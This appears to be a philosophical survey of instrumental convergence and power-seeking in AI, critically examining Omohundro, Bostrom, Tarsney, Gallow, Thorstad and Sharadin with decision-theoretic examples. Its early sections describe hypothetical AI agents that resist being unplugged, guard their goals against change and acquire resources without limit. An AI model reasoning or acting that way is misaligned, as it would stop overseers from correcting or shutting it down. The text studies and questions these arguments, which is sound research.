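# Instrumental convergence as a claim about improving one's position for later choices, and how to formalise it

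## The claim, where it comes from, and the tools for stating it

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. Without knowing whether a stranger hopes to open a bakery or sail to Norway, we can guess that more money, more free time or better information would help them. Savings also help a person who has not yet decided what to spend them on.

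We can also reason backwards, inferring from the means that there was some purpose. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a traveller who finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. The traveller cannot tell whether the builders were making cars or computers, but can be fairly sure that there were builders, because a great many projects require moving matter and energy efficiently.

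### Omohundro's chess robot

The claim became prominent because of worries about artificial intelligence. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recounts how Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. The general argument came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who claimed in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

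In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his conference presentation of the paper, Omohundro (2009) starts from a minimal definition of an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He argues that powerful systems of this kind will come to behave like the rational agents of economics, who maximise expected utility (roughly, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), because other agents can exploit anyone who doesn't. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. A system that can rewrite itself has an incentive to remove such flaws in advance.

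Omohundro then works out what follows if his rational agent, a robot, has the harmless goal of playing chess. The robot will play no more chess if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power and better algorithms would improve its play, so it has a reason to acquire them too. Omohundro (2013) points out in *Rational agents have universal drives* that the robot would play less chess if its owners made it care about checkers as well, so it also has a reason to guard its own goal. The goal itself includes no requirement to leave other people's computers or bank accounts alone.

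Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced each drive to a conditional. For example, if a robot aims to play chess well, and extra resources would improve its play, then it ought to try to acquire them. This version is more robust because it doesn't rely on the weak step from intelligence to expected-utility maximisation. An incoherent agent loses little if it never meets anyone able to exploit it. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's prediction, presents humans as possible counterexamples, since they do not maximise expected utility and seldom try to become more rational.

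The short version depends most on its middle premise, that resources help with this goal. This is a factual claim about the goal and the circumstances, and it can be false. Omohundro thinks it holds for almost any simple goal, though he admits "perverse" exceptions such as the goal of turning oneself off. In his talk, he also describes a few odd cases in which an agent has reason to change its own utility function. For instance, it might acquire a taste for retribution even at a loss to itself, and show this to its rivals as a deterrent.

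### Bostrom's thesis and the list of goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the claim and gave it its standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he says that several instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would increase an agent's chances of realising its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values.

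Bostrom relies here on his orthogonality thesis, the view that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If so, an observer cannot infer a highly intelligent agent's final goals from its intelligence, but may still be able to predict some of its instrumental goals.

Bostrom lists five kinds of convergent goal, with qualifications that later summaries tend to drop. The first is self-preservation. An agent whose goal lies partly in the future can often do more for it by still being around, even if it places no value on its own survival. For software that can copy itself, the survival of a particular machine may matter much less than the survival of the goal. This leads to the second kind, goal preservation, which he calls "goal-content integrity". An agent that keeps its present final goals is more likely to go on working for them. But an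 agent that nobody trusts might do well to adopt honouring its commitments as a new final goal and let others verify the change.

Cognitive enhancement is on the list because better reasoning and more information tend to improve decisions, but it is worthwhile only when the benefits exceed the resources it uses. An agent that doesn't value knowledge for its own sake gains nothing from information that will never affect its decisions. Bostrom's example of an animal that stops investing in cognition is the sea squirt. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there and digests part of its own brain. Better technology lets an agent turn the same inputs into more of what it values. But the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good instrumental reasons to do so, since the looms threatened to make their skills obsolete.

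The last entry is acquiring resources. With mature technology, an agent could use matter, energy and time for almost anything, and Bostrom argues that even an agent with a modest goal may want a lot of them. An agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips could, once it has made them, use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would be less useful than the one before, and the agent would continue only if using the resources had no relevant downside for it and no other action had higher expected utility.

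Other authors have proposed additions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, mentions keeping one's options open. Benson-Tilsen and Soares report Mark Waser's suggestion that cooperation and trade are also convergent, from which Waser drew the much more optimistic conclusion that intelligent systems must become ethical.

None of this requires a separate urge for each item. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for that reason. He points out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, yet hardly any of them feel a drive to do it. Arbital gives the example of people on an aeroplane, who bought tickets because they wanted to get somewhere, not because they like buying tickets. The claim is supposed to support predictions about broad classes of strategy, not particular acts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this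 to facing a very strong chess program, where a weaker player can't foresee the program's next move but can foresee that it will win.

### From a list to "power"

Omohundro and Bostrom said little about power as such, but many later authors grouped the other items under it. Tarsney explains why this is natural. A living agent has at least some power to pursue its goals, which it loses if it dies, and resources, information and better cognition all increase what it can achieve. The change matters because arguments about catastrophic risk from AI now rely on it. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, a critique of the formal results in this area, Thorstad identifies the convergence of power as the idea that the leading arguments appeal to.

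Grouping the convergent goals under the single heading of power is convenient but raises two difficulties. First, goal preservation fits less well than the others, since an agent whose goals are rewritten may keep all its power and use it for something else. (Tarsney thinks one could argue that every plausible convergent goal is a form of power or contributes to it, but he does not make the argument.) Second, the convergence claim may be trivial. Joseph Carlsmith, whose 2022 report on AI risk Tarsney quotes, remarks that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". If "power" just means whatever helps an agent get what it wants, then power is useful by definition. To be informative, the claim needs a definition of power that an observer could apply without already knowing what the agent wants.

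### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom does not say how useful a convergent goal has to be. Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. For example, a coin on the pavement would slightly raise most people's chances of getting what they want, but most people walk past it.

He is also loose about which final goals count. When he introduces the thesis, he describes objectives that are useful for "almost any final goal", but in the thesis itself he refers only to "a wide range". The second claim is much weaker, because a thousand different goals make a wide range but could still be a negligible fraction of all possible goals, if it makes sense to speak of fractions here at all.

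Whether a step is useful also depends on the agent's situation. Bostrom notes that an agent arriving after its competitors have secured all the accessible resources may have no opportunity to expand, and that an agent without the technology to exploit raw materials may have no reason to stockpile them. Similarly, Arbital observes that a good chess program protects its pawns in most positions but gives one up when that makes checkmate more likely. Saying that a step is useful for a wide range of goals and in a wide range of situations also doesn't specify which goals go with which situations. To predict what a particular agent will do, we need to know how many goals favour the step in the situation that agent faces.

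### The tools

Stating any of this precisely requires some vocabulary from decision theory, most of which can be introduced with one example. Suppose somebody is planning a day out, and there is a 30 per cent chance of rain.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. Suppose a dry day at the beach gets 1, a day at the museum 0.6 and a wet day at the beach 0. A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. Buying a beach ticket tonight gives the lottery "70 per cent dry beach, 30 per cent wet beach", and buying a museum ticket gives the museum for certain. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the beach ticket this is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, which is more than the museum's 0.6.

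Now add a pass that is valid for both places, so its holder can check the weather in the morning before deciding. A decision tree diagrams such a problem. Here it shows tonight's choice of ticket, then (for a pass holder) the weather, then the morning's choice, with an outcome at the end of every path. A contingency plan specifies what to do at every choice that may arise. For example, one plan is to first buy the pass, then go to the beach if it is dry and to the museum if it is wet.

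The available set of a position contains all the lotteries that an agent there can bring about by some contingency plan. A person holding the pass has four plans that leave nothing to a coin toss:

- beach if dry, museum if wet: expected utility 0.88
- beach whatever the weather: 0.7
- museum whatever the weather: 0.6
- museum if dry, beach if wet: 0.42

Tossing coins between these plans adds further lotteries, none of them better than the best of the four. Holding the pass is therefore worth 0.88 to this agent. In the notation of Tarsney, who calls contingency plans "strategies", the value of a position $t$ to an agent with utility function $u$ is

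$$u(t) = \max_{l \in \mathcal{L}(t)} u(l),$$

where $\mathcal{L}(t)$ is the available set and $u(l)$ the expected utility of the lottery $l$. An expected-utility maximiser takes the branch with the highest such value. This gives "better placed" an exact meaning for an agent whose goals are known. For someone who gives the museum 1 and everything else 0, the pass is worth no more than a museum ticket, so the numbers depend on the utility function, and the utility function is exactly what the observer in a convergence argument does not know.

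Tarsney assumes a finite set of outcomes and agents who maximise expected utility. He regards the second assumption as substantive, but it restricts how agents choose means and leaves them free to rank outcomes in any way.

Much of the technical literature uses a different model, the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and probabilities of moving from one state to another, which depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. For example, a delivery robot's state might be its location and battery charge, and it might earn a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers. Such a process can go on for ever, so researchers usually add discounting, which multiplies a reward $n$ steps ahead by $\gamma^n$, for some number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a parcel delivered two steps from now counts as 0.81. With $\gamma = 0.1$, it counts as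 0.01, and the robot has little reason to spend time recharging for later deliveries.

The choice of model affects how general a result can be. Tarsney objects that the theorems from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, assume that the final goal is a discounted sum of rewards over time. A decision tree has to end, but it allows any utility function over its outcomes.

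A small decision tree is enough to compare most of the ideas about convergence. An agent can go left, which leads to outcome A, or right, which leads to a second choice between B, C and D.

```
start --- left ----> A
  |
  +------ right ---> second choice ---> B, C or D
```

This tree has no chance events, neither move itself lowers the agent's utility, and the agent keeps the same utility function throughout. If the agent goes left, the available set contains only one lottery, A for certain. If it goes right, the set contains B, C and D, each for certain, and every random mixture of the three. Neither set includes the other, because going right gives up A.

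## Useful to have and rational to seek: two senses of "convergent"

Bostrom's statement of the thesis presents the usefulness of certain things as "implying" that many agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates the two claims. His "convergent instrumental value thesis" is that power, technology, resources and so on would probably be valuable for an agent to have, even if we know nothing about its desires. He keeps the name "instrumental convergence thesis" for the claim that it will probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. We can call these the value claim and the pursuit claim.

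The pursuit claim does not follow from the value claim. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is very unlikely to try to become one. He values the wealth less than the time it would take to acquire, and he might well fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the attempt requires, how likely it is to succeed, what happens if it fails and what the agent could do instead.

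Any argument about how an agent will behave needs the pursuit claim. Gallow complains that people often say an AI "will be incentivised" to acquire resources, which could mean either that resources would be useful to the AI or that the AI will pursue them. They can defend the phrase by showing only the first, then draw conclusions that require the second.

Some people have suggested to Gallow that the difference shrinks as intelligence grows, because a superintelligent agent could acquire resources with much smaller drawbacks than we can. He answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming that the drawbacks are small means assuming something about its desires. Given the orthogonality thesis, we should be sceptical of such assumptions. This answer is only partly convincing, because an agent's desires determine how much it minds giving up an afternoon, but not how many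 afternoons a job takes or how likely the job is to go wrong. Greater ability could reduce the time and the risk for agents with many different desires. However, it could also make other routes to the same goal easier, including routes that need few resources.

### How much of it agents would pursue

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims, which he states in terms of "values", meaning things such as power or money that an agent might pursue:

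- **Goal Realization:** several values would increase the chances of an agent's final goal being realised, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several values.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

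Goal Realization is close to Gallow's value claim, and Goal Pursuit is close to his pursuit claim. But Gallow asks what it would be rational for agents to do, while Thorstad asks what they would do, so predicting behaviour from Gallow's pursuit claim requires assuming that the agents are fairly rational. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* uses a similar pair of claims, whose strength depends on how rational the agents are and which goals they are likely to have. Arguments for catastrophe need the last claim on Thorstad's list, but he finds that several authors define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone. For example, Leonard Dung defines it as the claim that certain goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations.

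Thorstad uses himself as an example of someone who doesn't pursue everything useful. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. In Gallow's terms, these concerns make the robbery too costly for him.

The example is persuasive partly because we know roughly what philosophers care about. In a convergence argument, we are supposed not to know even roughly what the agent cares about. Tarsney suggests that if we are ignorant of this, we should consider an intrinsic aversion to seeking power as likely as an intrinsic attraction to it. So the bank example shows that an agent can have good reason not to seek useful things, but not that most agents would.

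Going from Goal Pursuit to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires a claim about how strongly agents pursue the goal. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he hopes to receive his salary every month. Far fewer people rob banks, and almost nobody tries to gain permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because most people find world domination unappealing, not just because they expect to fail. Similarly, an agent that likes to keep its options open may not want more options enough to cause a catastrophe to get them.

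Anyone arguing for the stronger claim therefore has to address what the agent would sacrifice. Thorstad describes two kinds of agent that might sacrifice a great deal. One gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. The other may give it some weight, but values another goal so highly that achievable progress outweighs the harm. Both descriptions concern what the agent values for its own sake, so showing that power is useful doesn't show that an agent fits either one.

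### When usefulness is true by definition

The value claim also risks being trivial, a problem that came up with Carlsmith's remark about power. Gallow agrees that power is always worth having if we define it as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, since an ability that costs nothing can't leave its owner worse off. But the same is true of cost-free birthday candles and a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena, and we should not conclude that superintelligent robots will seek either one.

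This definition also makes power relative to the agent's ends. Until we know those ends, we can't say what power would look like for that agent, or whether we would lose power if it gained some. Thorstad similarly points out that an agent could seek a better position from which to achieve its goals whether those goals are to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

Other authors define power as having more options. This makes the value claim informative, but Gallow doubts that it is always true. A longer list of options takes more time to consider, so it can be reasonable to prefer a short one that somebody else has selected. Having more options than other people may also cause resentment and damage relationships.

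Tarsney replies to the charge of triviality by defining power without reference to the agent's own goals. His definitions compare the lotteries that an agent can bring about from different positions. On the simplest definition, one position gives at least as much power as another if the agent can bring about every lottery from the first that it can from the second. An observer can check this without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney admits that his first results about these definitions are elementary, but he gives two reasons to find them interesting.

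One reason is that an agent that strictly prefers a position will give something up or take some risk to reach it. The person planning a day out, for example, values a pass for both the beach and the museum at 0.88 and a beach ticket at 0.7. If a faulty pass is worth 0, this person should still choose the pass if fewer than about 20 per cent of passes are faulty. If we knew only that the pass could do no harm, we could not conclude that anyone would take a risk for it.

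How far this answers the candle example depends on how much better the new position is. Candles may give an agent a few new possibilities, and some agents would give something up to get them. But Tarsney also describes a stricter kind of superiority, in which the better position extends what the agent can do in every direction. Any expected-utility maximiser that isn't indifferent between all outcomes would give up at least a little for such a position.

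The other reason is that these results partly vindicate more specific claims about survival, information and resources. A destroyed agent can have no further effect on the world. If it survives, it can get roughly the same result by doing nothing, and it can usually do other things too. Free information likewise never takes away a plan, since someone who checks the weather in the morning can still go to the beach whatever the weather turns out to be. The same goes for all-purpose resources if they help with anything the agent might try to do, though Tarsney says this involves quite a bit of idealisation.

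These definitions make the value claim informative, but they apply to few real choices, as Tarsney acknowledges. Most actions rule out some option that another action would have kept open. In the small decision tree, for example, going right rules out A. The tree also leaves out the effort of choosing, so Gallow's point about long menus still applies.

### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that we can't assess Bostrom's argument without an account of what it means to promote a goal. He accepts the common view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. For example, you have a reason to put up your umbrella if you want to stay dry and the umbrella is not full of holes.

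Bostrom's worrying conclusion also requires the premise that acting to acquire extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have. Sharadin admits that this seems intuitive, because an agent with more energy than it needs can sell the surplus and buy whatever it does need. But he thinks a claim that might justify restricting who can build AI, or even retreating to a bunker, should rest on more than intuition, so he tests the premise against two accounts of promotion.

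According to the probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more probable than some baseline. Choosing the baseline is difficult. Suppose Artie wants a job and will get it if he emails the department head or the dean, but not if he emails the college president. If he didn't email the head, he would email the dean. If the baseline is what would happen otherwise, emailing the head doesn't raise his chances, so it doesn't count as promoting his goal, even though it guarantees him the job.

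Using the probability just before the action as the baseline doesn't work either. Artie now has the job and wants tenure. He will probably publish regularly, so his chance of tenure is already about 91 per cent. If he publishes only sporadically, it will be 75 per cent, and if he never publishes, 0.1 per cent. On this account, publishing sporadically works against his goal because it lowers that chance. That seems wrong, because publishing sporadically still gives him a good chance of tenure, though not the best one.

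Sharadin's solution is to compare actions with each other. Doing one thing rather than another promotes a goal if the first makes the goal more likely than the second would. Writing to the head promotes getting the job when the alternative is writing to the president, but not when the alternative is writing to the dean. Other philosophers continue to defend probabilistic accounts in other ways. For example, *On Promoting the Dead Certain* (2017) answers the objection that these accounts give implausible results when a desire is already certain to be satisfied.

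The premise about resources is less alarming once we have to name the alternative to acquiring them. Sharadin agrees that acquiring extreme levels of resources rather than none would promote almost any goal. But this should worry us only if agents are likely to face a choice between those two options, and we could prevent that by giving every agent a basic income. He compares this to the case of Brett, who has a reason to eat people rather than poison for almost any goal he might have, but whom we need to avoid only if those are likely to be his only options.

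The premise would be more worrying if it compared extreme resources with moderate ones, but Sharadin thinks that version is false. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, he is just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Someone whose goal is to be middle-class would do better without the million.

On the other account of promotion, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the content of the goal more closely. If an agent wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach, each grain it counts improves the fit. One advantage of this account is that an agent can promote a goal it can't possibly achieve. But Sharadin argues that acquiring resources doesn't improve the fit unless the goal itself involves having them. If he wants gum, getting an extra dollar but no gum doesn't make the world fit his goal any better.

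A defender of convergence can object that fit alone is too narrow an account of instrumental reasons. Saving money to open a bakery is a standard example of taking the means to an end, but it doesn't bring any part of the bakery into existence. Sharadin notes that supporters of fit accounts usually add something about probability, which brings back the question of what to compare.

The best reply to that question is to accept that a comparison is needed. An expected-utility maximiser already compares each available action with all the others, so we can ask which action it should choose without a separate theory of promotion. Sharadin's argument shows that we need to know what the other actions are, but it doesn't rule out that most agents should choose the action that brings more resources.

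The defender could also dispute the gum example. A million dollars might help if the price of gum has risen or a dollar goes missing, just as extra resources let Bostrom's agent recount its 32 paperclips. But such a small improvement is worth pursuing only if the agent gives up almost nothing to get it.

Open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, look more promising for the defender because an agent could always use more resources. Sharadin replies that Bostrom hasn't shown that most possible goals are like this. He also distinguishes having extreme resources from pursuing them, which is typically harder than pursuing moderate resources and can do more damage if it fails. He would be happy to have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them, and Gallow says something very similar about becoming a billionaire. Even if the defender is right that having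 extreme resources would promote an agent's goals, whether it is rational to pursue them still depends on the difficulty and risks of the attempt.

### How likely is "likely"?

A reason to do something may be too weak to affect what an agent does. Sharadin asks only whether reasons exist, not how strong they are, but to predict what an agent will do, we need to know how probable an action is.

If an agent has $n$ available acts, Gallow looks for one that it will choose with a probability greater than $1/n$. An act can meet this modest standard and still be improbable. For example, people asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because they like round numbers, but they are very unlikely to pick either.

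Tarsney considers choices between two actions, each of which leads to a position. He starts with a ranking of positions and asks how often a random agent, whose utility function comes from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, would choose the higher-ranked one. This gives him three strengths of convergence:

- A ranking is **weakly convergent** if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one.
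- It is **strictly convergent** if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- It is **absolutely convergent** if the agent chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

The ranking has to meet the standard for every pair of positions it ranks, under any distribution of utility functions that satisfies Tarsney's general conditions.

The running example and two variations on it show the difference. Suppose A, B, C and D are the only outcomes, and no two ever have the same utility.

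| Going left leads to | Going right leads to | Probability of going right | Strongest standard that going right meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/2 | weak |
| A | a free choice of B, C or D | 3/4 | strict |
| an equal chance of A, B, C or D | a free choice of A, B, C or D | 1 | absolute |

In the original example (the middle row), each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The agent goes right if its favourite is B, C or D, so it goes right with probability 3/4. This meets Gallow's standard and the strict one, but not the absolute one, because a quarter of agents like A best and go left.

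In a choice between two actions, an action is more likely than the alternative exactly when its probability is above 1/2. With more actions, the most likely one can have a probability below 1/2. Suppose we add four more actions to the original example, leading to outcomes E, F, G and H. The agent now goes right with probability 3/8. This is three times the probability of any other action and well above Gallow's threshold of 1/6, but the agent will probably do something else.

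An act can also meet Gallow's standard in a choice among three or more acts without being the likelier one in any choice between two. In his example, three acts leave different amounts to chance, and the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. But when only two of these acts are available, the agent is equally likely to choose either. The act that leaves least to chance is more often both the best and the worst of the three.

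### Why rank positions?

Tarsney ranks positions, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom listed things, because an agent in a decision tree chooses between positions. To get more money, for example, it has to take a branch that may also lead to less free time or a greater chance of being destroyed. He therefore represents an agent's instrumental goals by its dispositions to choose some positions over others.

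A list that includes both resources and survival doesn't tell us what an agent will do when acquiring resources is dangerous. A ranking of positions can tell us, but only if it compares the two positions involved. A ranking also includes the comparison that Sharadin asks for, since a position always ranks above or below some other position.

A ranking supports the pursuit claim only if it applies to the branches that are actually available, including their risks. Suppose an agent prefers the free choice among B, C and D to A, but going right carries some risk of a terrible outcome before the agent gets to choose. The agent may then reasonably prefer A to going right, even though it would still prefer the free choice to A if both were available without risk.

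## What "most goals" means

The probability of 3/4 in the running example comes from treating A, B, C and D alike. An observer who already suspected that the agent liked A would give a lower probability. So before we can claim that most goals favour going right, we have to decide how much weight to give each possible goal.

### Why counting is not enough

Gallow proves that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires make the first act more rational and infinitely many others make the second more rational. In the running example, every agent that values A at 1 and everything else below 1 goes left, while every agent that values B at 1 and everything else below 1 goes right.

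Mathematicians compare the sizes of infinite collections by pairing off their members. On this measure, there are as many goals that favour left as goals that favour right, just as there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, so it can't show that most goals favour one side. Individual examples can't show this either. Gallow imagines an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources, because that would delay the milk, but we can't infer from this how common such goals are.

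To say what "most goals" favour, we need a measure, a rule for assigning sizes to collections of goals. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, each goal over four outcomes is a point in a four-dimensional cube, and the goals that favour going right fill three quarters of its volume. But volume is only one measure, and the geometry of the cube doesn't determine which measure to use. Suppose instead that the utilities of B, C and D are each a single random number, but A's is the highest of three random numbers. Then A has the highest utility half the time.

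Gallow and Tarsney both use probabilities to represent what an observer doesn't know. A face-down card already has a suit, even though an observer gives it a 1/4 chance of being a heart. Similarly, a random agent has one definite utility function, which it expects to keep, and it chooses at random only between options it values equally. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random or nearly so. Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that creating a superintelligent agent without careful planning would be like sampling from all possible desires.

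Bostrom's thesis also refers to a wide range of situations, which seems to require a second measure. Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all possible decisions, so he fixes the decision and varies only the desires.

### Two sets of conditions

Each philosopher lists conditions that a distribution should meet to represent ignorance of the agent's goals, then asks what follows from them. Neither settles on a single distribution.

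| | Gallow | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing outcomes | The observer expects every outcome to be equally good for the agent | Swapping utilities between outcomes never changes how probable an assignment of utilities is |
| High and low utilities | Each outcome is as likely to be a given amount above the mean as below it | No condition |
| Links between outcomes | Learning how much the agent values some outcomes reveals nothing about the others | Links are allowed if they survive swapping |
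| Excluded goals | No condition | Every region of the cube that has some volume also has some probability |
| Indifference to everything | No separate condition | Has probability zero |

Drawing each utility independently and uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1 meets all of these conditions. Other distributions meet only one of the two sets.

The **equal means** condition rules out expecting the agent to like one outcome more than another, but the observer can still be surer about some outcomes than others. Suppose the observer is almost certain that the agent values A at 0.5, but knows nothing about B, C and D. The agent goes left only if all three fall below 0.5, so it goes right with probability 7/8. If instead A is equally likely to be wonderful or dreadful and the other three are all close to 0.5, the agent goes right with probability 1/2. Gallow's conditions allow both cases,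 but Tarsney's swapping condition rules them out because exchanging the utilities of A and B would change the probabilities. Under Tarsney's condition, if ties have probability zero, each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, so the agent goes right with probability exactly 3/4.

**Symmetry about the mean** rules out expecting an agent to be easy to please, meaning that it finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible, or hard to please. This matters when an act's outcome is uncertain. Suppose an agent can have A for certain or toss a coin between B and C. Under Gallow's conditions, it is equally likely to prefer either option, and he proves the same for any two acts in a one-off decision. An easy-to-please agent is different. If each outcome independently has a 90 per cent chance of utility 1 and a 10 per cent chance of utility 0, the agent prefers A about 17 per cent of the time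 and the coin toss about 10 per cent of the time, and is otherwise indifferent. For a hard-to-please agent, with the chances of utility 1 and 0 reversed, the two preference percentages swap.

Tarsney uses this contrast to show how little his own conditions determine. In his example, there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. If exactly one outcome is bad (utility 0) and the rest are good (utility 1), the first position has an expected utility of 1 and the second 5/6. If exactly one outcome is good, the first has an expected utility of 1/3 and the second 1/2. Both assumptions treat the four outcomes alike. They exclude some goals, but a distribution over goals that excludes none can come as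 close to either as we like. So an observer who treats all outcomes alike may still be unable to say which position most agents would choose.

**Independence** rules out learning about the agent's attitude to one outcome from its attitude to another. Tarsney doesn't assume it. For example, his conditions allow for an agent that likes everything a little more than expected. But they don't allow the observer to think that the value of outcome A is a better guide to the value of outcome B than to the value of outcome C.

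The condition that no goal is excluded means we can't be certain in advance that the agent's favourite is not A, or that no agent cares about some extra option. A single utility function can still have probability zero, as a single point in the cube does. Tarsney needs the condition to show that, when one position offers everything another does and more, some agents will strictly prefer the first.

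**No agent is indifferent to everything.** An agent that values all outcomes equally has, in effect, no final goal, and would choose between left and right by tossing a coin. If one agent in five were like this, the probability of going right in the running example would fall from 0.75 to 0.70. Agents can still be indifferent between some outcomes. If three of the four outcomes have utility 1 and the other has 0, a random agent goes right with probability 5/8, because there are often equally good outcomes on both sides.

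### How finely to divide outcomes

The figure of 3/4 also depends on what we count as one outcome. Suppose A is a day at the beach, and going left actually leads to a choice among three minor variants that differ only in the colour of the towel. There are now six outcomes. If the agent's utilities for them are independent and continuous, each outcome is the favourite with probability 1/6, so the agent goes right with probability 1/2. With $k$ variants on the left and $m$ outcomes on the right, the probability of going right is

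$$\frac{m}{m+k}.$$

With 27 towels to choose from, it would be only 1/10. We could also merge B, C and D into the single outcome "not A", which would again give 1/2.

Few agents would care that much about towels. Suppose there is a probability $q$ that the agent cares about the colours, in which case we draw a separate utility for each variant. Otherwise it values all three the same. The probability of going right is then

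$$\frac{q}{2} + \frac{3(1-q)}{4} = \frac{3}{4} - \frac{q}{4}.$$

If $q$ is 0.1, the figure is 0.725. It also returns to about 3/4 if every agent distinguishes the colours but values them almost equally.

Tarsney's swapping condition can't hold for both ways of dividing the outcomes. If the six finer outcomes are interchangeable, an agent prefers its best variant of A to B three quarters of the time, so A and B are not interchangeable in the original list of four. The principle of indifference has long faced the same problem. It gives possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them, so the probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities.

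Using the finest possible division doesn't solve the problem, because it would count every arrangement of the sand as a separate outcome. Going to the beach could then seem attractive to most agents just because beaches have a lot of sand. Counting only the differences the agent cares about would be more sensible, but it requires some knowledge of its goals.

Some options can be compared without counting. If going right led to a free choice of A, B, C or D, with all the same towels, an agent that cares only about final outcomes could never do worse by going right. This would still hold if we divided the outcomes more finely, as long as every variant available on the left was also available on the right.

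### Should similar outcomes have similar values?

A general objection to independence is that agents usually value similar outcomes similarly. Learning how much an agent likes the beach with a red towel should tell us a lot about how much it would like the beach with a blue one. The objection also applies to Tarsney. He doesn't assume independence, but his swapping condition prevents an observer from linking the variants of A more closely to each other than to B. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the similar idea that a sophisticated agent would value a large network of near-identical harmless states much as it would value a single shutdown state.

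We could instead use a distribution that gives similar outcomes similar utilities. Gaussian processes, a standard family of distributions over functions, can do this. But first we would have to say which outcomes are similar. Two postage stamps that look the same to most people may differ greatly in value to a collector because one has a printing error. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we don't know which differences it will care about.

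This is a good reason not to rely on our own sense of similarity, but it does little to justify independence, which assumes that a towel's colour is likely to matter to the agent as much as the difference between a beach and a museum. Someone unsure which differences matter should spread probability over several standards of similarity, and the three towels would be nearly equivalent under most of them.

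Taking similarity into account can make convergence stronger or weaker. When the variants of A are alike, the probability of going right rises from 1/2 back towards 3/4. It falls from 3/4 towards 1/2 when B, C and D are alike, because the agent effectively has only one option on the right. How strongly agents tend to go right depends on how many options differ in ways they are likely to care about. Anyone who claims that most goals favour a step therefore has to defend some view about this, even if they reject Gallow's.

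### The goals that training produces

A more radical objection is that all these measures are arbitrary, and that to predict what AI systems will do, we need to know how often the processes that create them produce each goal. Thorstad makes a version of this objection using himself as an example. Given the choice of helping an old lady across the street or robbing her, he values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. If we swapped the numbers, he would rob her. But it doesn't follow that he could easily have had the swapped values, since people don't acquire their values by shuffling numbers.

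Thorstad then adds two more options, blackmail and murder, which he values at −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four acts, and some crime comes out best in 18 of them. The share of assignments that favour crime has risen from 1/2 with two options to 3/4 with four, the same as the share that favours going right in the running example. Yet the extra opportunities for crime did little to make him more likely to become a criminal. He argues that the same could be true of an AI system that is fairly good at learning values and trains in reasonably well-chosen environments.

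Tarsney can reply that he is describing a default tendency. His reconstruction of the argument for catastrophic risk includes a separate premise that, before deploying an agent, it is hard to be very confident that training has removed such a tendency. Facts about training bear on that premise and don't refute the claim about random agents. That much is right, but if trained systems never have anything like random goals, it's unclear why the tendency of random agents should be the default for them.

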